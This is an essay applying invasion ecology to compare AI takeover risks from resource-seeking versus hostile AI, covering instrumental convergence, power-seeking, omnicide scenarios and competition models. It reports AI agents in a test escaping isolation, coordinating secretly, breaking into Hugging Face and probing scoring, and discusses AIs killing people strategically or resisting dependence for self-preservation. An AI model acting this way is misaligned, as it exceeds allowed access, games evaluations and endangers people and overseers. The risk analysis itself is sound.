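# Resource-Competing AI and Hostile AI: Which Threatens Humans More

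## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about systems that people might build and then fail to control. Some of these systems would be hostile, meaning that harming or killing people is itself a goal. Others would be resource-seeking, meaning that they pursue energy, matter, land, computing power or money for their own ends and have no wish to harm people as such. Ecology suggests a way to compare the two, because biologists have long records of what happens when a new species arrives and competes with native species or eats them.

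Writers on AI have likened machines to a species before. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (the last word is short for existential risk) collects several versions. Humans decide what becomes of other animals mainly because of their cognitive abilities, the reasoning goes, so humans would lose control of the future to anything with greater ones. That argument treats AI as a rival but leaves open what sort of rival it would be. The comparison with introduced species fills the gap, and it yields a more comforting argument:

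1. When people carry a species to a new place, a newcomer that competes with the natives for food, light or space rarely drives them extinct, while a newcomer that eats them often does.
2. A resource-seeking AI would stand to people as an introduced competitor stands to a native species, and a hostile AI would stand to them as an introduced predator does.
3. Whatever keeps competitors from finishing off the natives would also operate between AI and people.
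4. So a resource-seeking AI threatens people less than a hostile AI would.

The argument needs the claim, which is easy to leave out, that the same restraining causes would operate among machines. A pattern among snails and grasses is no guide to machines unless its causes also apply to them.

The comparison of AI to a competitor can also be disputed. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list three ways one species can drive another extinct: competition for resources, hunting and over-consumption, and changes to the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. They see the relationship as more like mutual dependence than rivalry, because people supply AI systems with energy, raw materials and chips. They grant that this might change if the economy were fully automated, from mines to data centres.

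*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) roughly defines an AI agent as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions barely meets this definition, but it comes much closer when it runs inside a program that lets it plan, act and adjust to the results.

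A misaligned AI is one whose goals depart from what its developers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The worrying cases involve a much larger departure, such as an agent that cares far too little about humans losing their power.

AI takeover means misaligned AI systems gaining effectively all power over human affairs. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term more narrowly, excluding power that AI systems get by paying or trading with people, provided the systems largely keep their bargains. A resource-seeking AI might get much of what it wants that way.

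### Why an AI might seek resources

The usual reason for expecting AI agents to seek energy and land is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these intermediate goals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

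Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk transcript, gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. It cannot play if it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, and more matter and energy would let it build and run more computers. Omohundro named space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal. He added that such a system has no particular reason, at the outset, to care whom it hurts in getting them. This reasoning does not assume that anyone gave the robot a wish to do harm.

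Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a small goal may keep acquiring resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count, because each check makes it slightly more certain. If acquiring resources requires no sacrifice and the agent has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi can always use more computers. It might cooperate with people as long as that yielded more digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits without them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and certainly are physical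 resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, summarized this idea in a remark that LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* quotes. He said that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. The remark does not fit the analogy well, because ecologists call an animal that kills another for its matter a predator, regardless of its feelings. The AI Yudkowsky describes is motivated by resources, but it may behave more like a predator than a competitor.

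Thorstad raises the leading objection, that agents may not pursue everything that would be useful for their goals. Defenders of convergence establish, at most, that power and resources would help with a wide range of goals. To predict catastrophe, they must also show that a wide range of agents will pursue power and resources, and will do so to such an extent that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

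A capable AI might have scruples of the same sort. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and offered the moral reasons. (An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of conduct, though it does count against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction with lethal literalness.)

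Tarsney concedes part of the objection in his reply to an earlier paper by Thorstad and related work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who wrote *Instrumental Convergence?*. In Tarsney's model, an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing the utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out only total indifference. He defines an agent's power as the set of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about from its current situation.

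Suppose position A offers every gamble that position B offers, and some others. The best gamble in A is then at least as good as the best in B whatever the agent's utilities are, and for some utilities it is better. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose A, and to this extent power is a convergent goal.

Most real choices do not nest this way, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what a random agent will choose. An agent content with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few worst, while one that is hard to please wants the means to bring about the few best. There is no general answer to which of these gives more power. The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. It may be of little use when an agent has many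 rivals of similar strength and grabbing power requires large sacrifices.

Tarsney answers the point about scruples by saying that someone who knows nothing of an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to want it. That seems right, but developers know something about what their training produces, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. He also does not claim that one agent's power must come at another's expense. For example, if friends ordering a pizza all defer to whoever speaks up, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Agents become rivals when they want different things and will not give way.

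An incident in July 2026, the month after Thorstad's paper, bears on how readily agents pursue a goal that would be useful to them. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September that the agents had also tried to get better internet access because it might help the group in general. The agents therefore pursued a convergent goal that their instructions did not contain, but on a far smaller scale than Thorstad says the argument for catastrophe requires.

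### Four routes to human deaths

The terms "hostile" and "resource-seeking" describe an AI's goals, and an AI of either kind might kill people in more than one way. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. This report uses some of those cases, but comparing AIs with competitors and predators also requires sorting them by the reason people are killed.

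Death by hostility happens because someone or something wants people dead. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, that wish begins with groups of people who long for the end of humanity. They rehearse it in simulated worlds, training themselves and their AI systems until the plan works, and then carry it out. Redwood Research considers how the wish might arise in an AI by accident. Because people figure prominently in training, an AI could end up with preferences about people in particular, and those preferences might be bad for people. Redwood thinks this is unlikely but not negligible.

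In strategic killing, an AI kills people because they obstruct or threaten some other goal. Humans who have built one powerful AI could build another that might become its rival. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" This motive gives an AI no reason to kill people who cannot interfere with it. Redwood Research adds that killing a large part of the population may make a takeover more likely to succeed, especially for an AI that is not overwhelmingly strong.

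By-product death is caused by an activity that was not aimed at people. The standard case is industrial expansion, the rapid growth of automated mines, factories, power plants and data centres run by AI. Redwood Research mentions expansion that boils the oceans. This is habitat change on Richards and colleagues' list, and it fits neither the competitor nor the predator category.

People die from loss of livelihood when they can no longer get what they need to live. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of unintended omnicide, robots come to do nearly all the work and most of the buying. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food on it. Harvests shrink, fewer and fewer people can compete for food, and most of those who remain starve. This is the closest of the four routes to what ecologists mean by competition. But the same scenario also includes by-product death,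 from pollution that is toxic to humans and harmless to machines, and strategic killing, by machines that kill violent protesters as pests.

Some cases are hard to classify. Critch and Tsimerman end another scenario with AI systems harvesting the biosphere, including humans, for fuel and building material, and they classify it as intentional. Redwood Research lists disassembly of the biosphere under industrial expansion. If the AI systems take carbon wherever they find it, by-product death is the better label.

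### What "threatens less" means

The conclusion that a resource-seeking AI "threatens less" than a hostile one can mean two things. It can be about deadliness, meaning that if an AI of each kind existed and had power over people, the resource-seeking one would do less harm. It can also mean that resource-seeking AI makes up a smaller share of the total risk, which depends as well on how likely each kind is to exist and gain power. The expected harm from each kind is the probability that it exists and gains power, multiplied by the harm it would then do.

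An AI can be the less deadly threat and still account for more of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile AI has a 1% chance of gaining power and would then kill 90% of humanity, while a resource-seeking AI has a 20% chance and would kill 30%. The hostile AI is three times as deadly, but it accounts for an expected loss of 0.9% of humanity (0.01 × 0.9), against 6% for the resource-seeking one (0.2 × 0.3). The record of biological invasions concerns what newcomers do once they have arrived, so it bears on deadliness. The dispute between Thorstad and Tarsney bears mostly on likelihood. Redwood Research attributes only a small fraction of expected deaths to AI that actively wants to kill, partly because it considers such a wish improbable.

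The answer also depends on how one measures harm. Extinction is the strictest measure, and Redwood Research counts it only if an AI takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. A catastrophe that killed nine in ten people would not count as extinction, even though more than seven billion people would die. Ecologists who count extinctions would likewise count a native species reduced to a remnant as a survivor, and the premise about introduced competitors uses the same measure. Even a count of deaths can miss a population decline caused by fewer births, a possibility that Critch and Tsimerman deliberately set aside.

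Loss of control can occur without anyone dying. In the scenario that ends with the harvested biosphere, the humans who survive the earlier war live for a time under AI rule. Their lives are pleasant and entertaining, but they have no say in what happens next. By this measure, takeovers by a resource-seeking AI and a hostile AI are equal because humans lose control in both, even if the death tolls differ by billions.

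## What biological invasions show about competitors and predators

The argument's first premise, that introduced competitors rarely drive native species extinct while introduced predators often do, comes from research on biological invasions. In a biological invasion, people carry a species to a place it could not have reached by itself, and it spreads there. Ecologists have tested the premise mostly by counting how many introduced species established themselves and how many native species then disappeared, and by identifying what killed them.

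### Extinctions after competitors and predators arrive

More than 4,000 plant species that people brought to North America now reproduce there in the wild, and they make up about a fifth of the continent's flora. In *Biotic Globalization* (2003), the ecologist Mark Davis found no evidence that competition from any of them had eliminated a native species. If competition between plants commonly eliminated the losing species, so many introductions should have produced at least a few clear cases.

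Dov Sax and Steven Gaines found much the same on islands, in *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008). Oceanic islands have nearly as many naturalized plant species as native ones, so their floras have roughly doubled, and few native plants have died out. New Zealand, for example, has about 2,000 native plant species and about as many naturalized ones, and has lost three natives. Island animals fared far worse, because introduced predators exterminated many of them.

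Zimmer (2008) reported in the *New York Times* that the work surprised ecologists because they had often supposed that a place has a fixed number of niches, or ways for a species to live there. Once these were full, a new species could establish itself only if a native died out. The islands show no sign of filling up. Sax and Gaines attributed four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to invaders to introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats. Sax explained to Zimmer why predators differ from competitors: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A plant that outcompetes a native on damp soil may be unable to do so on dry soil, where the native survives.

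The best-known case of predation comes from Lake Victoria in East Africa, where people introduced the Nile perch in 1954 as a source of food. The perch preyed heavily on the native cichlids, a family of small freshwater fish. *Biological invasions* (2013), a review of the field, puts the loss at more than 200 species.

*Invasive Predators and Global Biodiversity Loss* (2016), by Tim Doherty and colleagues, linked invasive mammalian predators to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, 58% of the modern extinctions known in those three groups. Another 596 species were threatened but still alive. The total in the title of Island Conservation's *Invasive Predators Implicated in 738 Extinctions in 500 Years* includes these surviving species. A broader survey, *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, compares introduced plants, mammals, reptiles, fishes, molluscs, earthworms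 and insects. It concludes from observational evidence that alien predators are "far more likely" than alien competitors to cause extinctions.

More recent work covers many more species but does not separate competitors from predators. Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona examined 912 plant and animal species that went extinct over the past 500 years. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports that they most often linked island extinctions to invasive species and continental ones to habitat loss. It mentions "predators and competitors" together, with rats, pigs and goats as the examples. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces past island extinctions mainly to invasive species and overexploitation, and also treats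 invasive species as one category. These studies confirm that invaders are deadly on islands, but the contrast between competitors and predators still rests on the older work.

### How fair the comparison is

Most of the evidence about competition concerns plants, which seldom die out from any cause, while most of the evidence about predation concerns vertebrates. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that have disappeared since 1500, only 12 of them plants. That is 0.17% of the plant genera that conservationists have assessed, compared with 1.6% of bird genera. Part of the gap between Davis's findings on plants and Doherty's on birds may therefore exist because plants are hard to exterminate, since they can survive in a small patch or as seed in the soil.

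The contrast seems to hold within each group, although the evidence is thinner. Among vertebrates, Sax and Gaines's four-fifths figure leaves at most a fifth of the extinctions for competition, disease and other causes combined. For plants, the equivalent of a predator is an animal that eats them. European explorers released pigs and goats on the Hawaiian Islands as meat for later voyagers, and settlers added cattle, sheep and deer. In *Where have all the flowers gone*, Prosser and Brain (2024) describe the effect of these animals' grazing on native plants as profoundly negative.

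A second difficulty concerns the word "often". Doherty's 58% is the share of extinctions in which a predator was involved. To predict what a new predator will do, we would need the share of introduced predators that caused an extinction. Many introductions of predators must have caused none, and a few species, above all rats and cats, account for much of the damage. Davis's figure starts with the newcomers and counts the losses that followed, so the two numbers cannot be compared directly. The record does support the claim that when an invader has exterminated a native animal, it has usually done so by eating it.

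Extinction risk also depends heavily on location. Zhang and colleagues compiled data on 31,865 land vertebrate species and found that 236 of the 7,569 living only on islands had died out since 1500, or 3.12%, compared with 72 of the rest, or 0.30%. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives the usual explanation that island species have little experience of mammalian predators and nowhere to flee. Continental prey generally have both the experience and room to escape. But Zhang and colleagues also found invasive species over-represented among the causes of extinction for continental mammals.

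It is unclear which group humans resemble. Unlike most island animals, they are widespread, living on every continent and in nearly every climate. But they have never faced an opponent more intelligent than themselves, and they cannot leave the Earth in any numbers. If the lethality of predators depends on prey being naive and confined, the invasion record is weaker evidence about hostile AI than the ranking alone suggests, and how much weaker depends on whether people would be naive.

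### Competitors that may have exterminated a native

The premise contains the word "rarely", so a few exceptions would not refute it. Two of the best candidates matter here because of how the competitors did their damage.

Night geckos of the genus *Nactus* once lived throughout the Mascarene Islands, the Indian Ocean group that includes Mauritius and Réunion, but now survive only on small islands off Mauritius. In *The Need for Enemy-Free Space* (2005), Nik Cole, Carl Jones and Stephen Harris blamed their disappearance on the house gecko, an Asian species that travels with people. When they put both species in large outdoor enclosures, the house geckos drove the night geckos out of the crevices that shelter them from predators and bad weather. The case is strong but circumstantial, because people had also brought rats and cats to the islands, which eat geckos.

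The second case is the rice rats of the Galápagos, several species of which disappeared after black rats arrived on ships. One species still lives alongside black rats on the island of Santiago. Donna Harris and David Macdonald studied it for *Interference Competition between Introduced Black Rats and Endemic Galápagos Rice Rats* (2007) and concluded that black rats harm it through direct encounters. A disease carried by black rats could also explain the earlier extinctions, but nobody tested the last animals for it.

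In both cases the invader seems to have harmed its rival directly as well as using up food. Ecologists call it interference competition when an animal blocks, drives off or kills its rival, and exploitative competition when it harms the rival only by using up what both need. The exceptions give little reason to think that exploitative competition alone exterminates species, but they show that a competitor that fights can be much more dangerous than one that only uses up shared resources.

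The black rat also shows that the categories of competitor and predator overlap. Rodents are among the worst predators in Doherty's tally because they eat eggs, chicks and small animals, but on the Galápagos the black rat appears as a competitor. An invasive species can compete with one native species and eat another, or do both to the same one. An AI with a single goal could be just as hard to classify.

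### Steep declines without extinction

A species can lose most of its range to a competitor without being counted as extinct. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* reports that introduced fire ants reduced the diversity of native ants by 70% in one study, and that zebra mussels substantially reduce the number of native bivalve species where they settle. The native species also live elsewhere, so the losses were local. For the animals that used to live in the invaded places, the result was the same as if their species had died out.

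In Florida, gardeners plant the Mexican petunia, an ornamental herb, and stormwater carries its seeds and fragments into nearby floodplain forests, where it forms dense single-species stands that displace native plants. In Ireland, ecologists have investigated whether the greater white-toothed shrew, a recent arrival, is replacing the smaller pygmy shrew. *Invading and Expanding* stresses that the cause is hard to isolate. Earlier work had found that the new shrew and the introduced bank vole had a combined effect on both the pygmy shrew and the woodmouse, and the species overlap in diet and habitat. The woodmouse, though treated as native in this comparison, was probably an early human introduction itself.

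The premise is only about extinctions, so it offers no reassurance about losses on this scale. By the same measure, little would be wrong with a future in which AI systems took the good land and a few million humans survived in places the machines had no use for.

### Whether the record is too short

Some native species that now survive only in remnants may already be doomed. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for extinctions that past events have made inevitable but that have not yet happened. For example, the last trees of a long-lived species may stand for centuries after they can no longer produce seedlings. Sax and Gaines raised this possibility, asking whether the rarity of native plant extinctions was a misleading measure of the invaders' effects.

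Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine looked for such a debt in *Plant Invasions and Extinction Debts* (2013). They studied a California landscape where European grasses cover most of the ground and native plants persist in scattered patches of soil that the grasses do not tolerate well. A population in any one patch may die out by bad luck, and the species then depends on seeds from other patches to recolonize it. The invasion shrank the patches, so they produced fewer seeds and lost their populations more often, and seeds had more trouble crossing the grass between them. Using field measurements and a model of the patch network, Gilbert and Levine found that the invasion had greatly reduced the natives' chances of lasting. Extinction could take hundreds of years, even where the model predicted it was certain.

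*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) examines what might make modern invasions worse than ancient ones. The fossil record shows few if any extinctions from competition when species migrated between continents in prehistory. One explanation is that every species faces the same trade-offs. A plant that uses more of its resources to spread its seeds has less left to compete for light and nutrients, so good colonizers are poor competitors, and no newcomer is best at everything.

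People can free an invader from this limit by adding more of it from outside, as ranchers do when they sow pasture grasses over large areas year after year, or by leaving its natural enemies behind. On average, 473 European plant species that naturalized in the United States carried 84% fewer kinds of fungi and 24% fewer kinds of viruses there than at home.

Catford and colleagues simulated communities of 20 plant species that could coexist indefinitely because of a trade-off between colonizing and competing. They then turned a species in the middle of the competitive ranking into an invader by giving it a steady supply of seeds from outside. In one community, the smallest supply they tried eventually eliminated three of the ten weaker competitors, twice that supply eliminated five, and four times eliminated seven. The stronger competitors were unaffected. The invader gradually became more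 common and the weaker competitors rarer, with extinctions accumulating over centuries. The pattern was the same across 250 simulated communities, and lowering the invader's death rate, which represents escape from its enemies, had a similar effect. Raising the death rate of every species, as fire, trampling or storms might, generally caused more extinctions and faster ones. If the outside supply stopped, most of the natives could recover, although they remained vulnerable while they were rare.

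The simulations show only that competition could create an extinction debt, and Catford and colleagues note that most introduced species never become dominant or displace natives. Davis's count also gives some reason to doubt that the debt is large. Some North American invaders arrived almost four centuries ago, and the extinctions in a debt would be spread over time, so a large debt should have produced a few by now. But many of the 4,000 species came much later, and with a time lag of hundreds of years, most of any extinctions they cause would still be ahead. It is therefore more accurate to say that introduced competitors have rarely caused extinctions so far than to say that they rarely cause them.

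The conditions in the simulations also matter for AI. A weed that depends on its own seeds can spread no faster than its existing plants allow, whereas machines could come from factories thousands of miles away, even if earlier machines had done badly in the same place. They would face human opponents but no diseases or natural enemies. In these respects, a resource-seeking AI looks more like the subsidized invader than like the prehistoric migrants that left their competitors alive. However, a slow decline of the kind Gilbert and Levine describe could take longer than the 300 years allowed by Redwood Research's definition of extinction.

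### When competition is counted as habitat loss

The most serious problem for the premise is how ecologists assign causes. When a farmer clears a forest to grow wheat, the wheat takes the light, water and soil that the forest plants had used, and the farmer takes the energy that would have fed the forest's animals. In ordinary language, people have outcompeted those species for land, but extinction databases record the cause as habitat loss.

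Prosser and Brain follow this convention. (Brain works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, which has a stake in their findings on pesticides but none in this question.) They used government recovery plans for threatened and endangered plants in the United States to identify the main cause of each plant's decline. Non-native species were the main cause for 407 plants, habitat alteration for 240 and development for 217. Non-native species included invasive plants, insect pests and grazing animals, so the category mixes competitors with consumers. Habitat alteration covered agriculture, logging and mining. A prairie flower therefore falls under non-native species if an introduced weed displaces it, but under habitat alteration if introduced wheat does. Prosser and Brain note that many staple crops are non-native and have displaced native species, but they call this habitat loss.

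According to their figures, the United States had no large-scale cultivation in 1700 and about 520 million acres of cropland by 1990. Between 1850 and 1950, its grasslands shrank by 260 million acres, mostly because farmers ploughed them. Davis's finding that introduced plants have eliminated no native species by competition does not cover this conversion to cropland, because Davis was asking about plants that spread on their own.

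There are good reasons to keep the categories apart. A conservationist trying to save a species needs to know whether to pull up weeds or stop bulldozers. Clearing land also does more than use up a resource. Ploughing kills plants directly, and a forest bird that dies when a farmer cuts down its nesting trees was not competing with the farmer for insects. In the terms used for AI, many such deaths are by-product deaths.

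Yet the distinction matters less if the question is what happens when a newcomer wants the resources and has no wish to harm the natives. Farmers who clear forests fit that description. If clearing forests counts as competition, the first premise no longer holds in general. Introduced predators would still have caused the most completed extinctions, because most of those happened on islands where invaders were the usual cause. But competition would become a major cause instead of a negligible one, and the leading cause on the continents. It would also be the leading current threat, since Stolte reports that most species now at risk live on mainlands and face habitat destruction.

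The evidence supports only a narrower version of the premise. Competitors that take a share of the resources within an existing habitat rarely exterminate native species, at least over a few centuries, but a competitor that can convert whole habitats to its own use can exterminate many of them without intending to. Humans are the only clear example of this second kind, so the evidence comes from one species, though from thousands of its encounters with others. A resource-seeking AI that covered farmland with solar panels and data centres would do to people what farmers did to prairie plants, so we could infer little about its effects from the low extinction rate among the competitors of weeds and house geckos.

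### The analogy as AI researchers use it

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider whether people could bargain with a more powerful AI, and suggest that an invasive species may be a better analogy for it than a predator. A predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction, they reason, because it needs the prey to survive, but such protective circumstances do not always exist. Predator and prey also occupy different niches, whereas developers design AI systems to do what humans do and so to occupy the human niche. According to the paper, a native species facing an invader with large structural advantages tends to end up "in a diminished role, if it survives at all".

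This nearly reverses the ranking in the first premise by treating predators as safer neighbours than competitors, but the record of introduced predators does not support it. A predator that depends on a single kind of prey will starve as that prey becomes scarce, but cats and rats can live on common animals while they kill the last of a rare one. Dependence protects the prey only when the predator has no substitute, and the Nile perch had hundreds of species to choose from. People would have a similar protection if an AI still needed human labour, but Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to try to end that dependence.

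Their claim about competitors is better supported, partly because of its wording. They cite *The Evolutionary Impact of Invasive Species* (2001), Harold Mooney and Elsa Cleland's review of how invaders change the course of evolution. The review lists several ways invaders affect natives, including competitive exclusion, in which one competitor disappears from a place because another uses the shared resources better, and niche displacement, in which the native survives by living differently. The others are hybridization, predation and ultimately extinction. The list supports the "diminished role" well enough, but it does not show how often competition ends in extinction. Supporting "if it survives at all" requires either the rare exceptions or some other cause of death, and the counts by Davis and by Sax and Gaines suggest that survival in a diminished role is by far the more common outcome.

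After invasive species, Bengio and colleagues give a second example, the mass loss of species to human activities that were not intended to harm biodiversity. This analogy suits their purpose better because people had the power to remake other species' habitats and did not need to hate or eat the species they displaced. Whether current losses amount to a mass extinction is disputed. Wiens and Saban argue that they do not, since fewer than 2% of bird and mammal genera have died out.

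## Why competition usually stops short of extinction

Native competitors rarely drive each other extinct, and ecologists explain this mostly by the stronger competitor reaching its own limits before it uses up everything the weaker one needs. This condition can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, which also show how the protection can fail. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) begins to apply such models to AI and derives three indicators of risk from theoretical ecology.

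### When a rare species can recover

The standard model of competition is a pair of equations that carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on them in the 1920s. Each equation gives the rate at which one species' population changes:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂]

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which N₁ changes over time.
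- r₁ is the fastest rate, per head, at which species 1 can grow. It reaches this rate when it is rare and has no rival.
- K₁ is the carrying capacity of species 1, the largest population that the available resources can sustain when the rival is absent.
- a₁₂ is the per-head effect of species 2 on species 1. A value of 0.5 means that two rivals hold back species 1 as much as one extra member of species 1 would.
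- r₂, K₂ and a₂₁ are the same quantities for species 2.

To find out whether species 1 can persist, Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, use a test that ecologists call invasion analysis. Let species 2 have the place to itself, so that N₂ equals K₂, and then add a handful of species 1, so that N₁ is almost zero. The growth rate of species 1 per head is then r₁ × (1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁). This is positive only if

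K₁ > a₁₂K₂.

A rare species recovers if its carrying capacity exceeds its rival's carrying capacity multiplied by the rival's per-head effect on it. If both species meet this condition, they coexist.

Suppose that both capacities are 100 and both per-head effects are 0.5. Each species passes, because 100 exceeds 0.5 × 100. Setting both growth rates to zero gives the population at which species 1 settles, (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁), which here is 50/0.75, or about 67. Species 2 settles at 67 too. Now raise the rival's capacity and leave everything else alone:

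| Rival's carrying capacity | First species settles at | Rival settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 33 | 133 |
| 190 | 7 | 187 |
| 250 | 0 | 250 |

The first species shrinks steadily as the rival's capacity grows, and disappears once that capacity reaches 200, because half of 200 equals the first species' capacity of 100. There are more rivals in the last row than in the first, but each one consumes no more.

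If species 1 is humanity and species 2 is a population of machines, a₁₂K₂ is the number of people whose resources the machines would use at their carrying capacity. People survive in the model if that number is smaller than the number the Earth could support without the machines. This condition is the same whether there are many small machines or a few large ones, and whether or not they take any notice of people.

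People are the established species, which may give them an advantage. If both capacities are 100 and both per-head effects are 1.5, neither species can increase from small numbers while the other is abundant, so whichever is already abundant keeps the other out. But this advantage disappears if the newcomer's capacity rises above 150. It also protects only against newcomers that arrive in small numbers, and companies can build AI systems in large numbers.

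The equations treat the per-head effects as constants, but Cui and colleagues derive them as approximations that hold near a particular balance of populations and resources. An estimate made while AI uses little land and energy could be badly wrong once it uses a lot. The basic equations also leave out fighting, although *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) extends them to open hostility.

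### What decides the winner

David Tilman, one of the ecologists behind the simulations of invading plants, worked out a rule that specifies what species compete for, which the Lotka-Volterra equations do not. Each species needs a minimum level of a resource for its births to keep up with its deaths. Tilman called this level R* ("R-star"). When several species compete for a single scarce resource, the one with the lowest R* wins.

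Suppose two kinds of algae need phosphate. One needs 2 units per litre to maintain its population, and the other needs 5 (the figures are invented). The first keeps multiplying and using up phosphate until only 2 units per litre remain. The second begins to decline as soon as the level falls below 5, and it never recovers.

Tilman tested the theory on four species of algae. *A density functional theory for ecology across scales* reports that in his experiments, data on each species grown alone could predict the outcome when any two grew together. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, about 75% of the tests in a later meta-analysis supported the theory. Ecologists have much less evidence from natural communities in changing conditions.

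Under the rule, the competitor that can live on less has the advantage. An AI economy that needed rich ores and dense power supplies would stop growing while poorer supplies remained for people, however much it consumed. But a technologically advancing AI could redesign its equipment to run on poorer supplies. People can improve their farms and wells, but a human body still needs about the same amount of food and water. The rule also assumes that both competitors draw on a common pool, as algae do in a flask. Someone who fences off a field can starve the neighbours even if he needs as much grain as they do.

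*Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* sets out two conditions under which species competing for more than one resource can coexist. Each species must be limited by a different resource, and each must consume more of the resource that limits it most. For example, if a shortage of refined metals stopped machines from growing in number while a shortage of food limited people, the machines might stop expanding before they had taken the farmland. This would hold only while the metals stayed scarce.

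The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, combines overlap in resource use with competitive ability in a single condition:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ (rho) measures how much the two species' resource use overlaps, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). To calculate a species' competitive ability, κ (kappa), Chesson takes the most it could harvest from undepleted resources, subtracts what it needs to maintain itself, and divides the result by the sensitivity of its growth to changes in supply. The species coexist if the ratio of their abilities lies between the two limits.

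With complete overlap, both limits equal 1, so the slightest advantage is enough for the stronger species to eliminate the weaker one. With an overlap of two-thirds, the stronger species needs more than one and a half times the other's ability to eliminate it, and with an overlap of one-tenth, it needs more than ten times. In the worked example, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio of abilities equals the ratio of capacities, so the rival eliminates the first species only if its capacity is more than twice as large.

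Among plants and animals, slow evolution and trade-offs usually keep differences in ability small enough that partial overlap in resource use protects the weaker side. Technology has no known comparable limit, short of physical ones. If the two sides' resource use overlaps at all, a large enough advantage can overcome that protection, and an AI that kept improving might gain such an advantage.

### Whether the same brakes would hold with AI

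Several brakes on exclusion can operate at once, as they do among foxes in northern Manitoba. The red fox is larger than the Arctic fox, and during the twentieth century it extended its range more than 1,700 kilometres northwards into Arctic fox country. Warret Rodrigues and Roth (2023), in *Coexistence of two sympatric predators in a transitional ecosystem*, tracked 17 foxes by satellite collar in spring, when food is scarce and both species need dens. (Sympatric species live in the same area.)

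The forest patches held almost only red foxes, and the sea ice almost only Arctic foxes. Red foxes cope poorly with the tundra and live there at low density, and they seemed to compete with one another at least as much as with Arctic foxes. The sample is small, and Warret Rodrigues and Roth warn that this coexistence may not last. If warming spreads the habitats that suit red foxes, their numbers could rise enough to eliminate Arctic foxes from the area. Coexistence with AI could also be temporary, because whatever limits competition today may depend on conditions that the stronger competitor can change.

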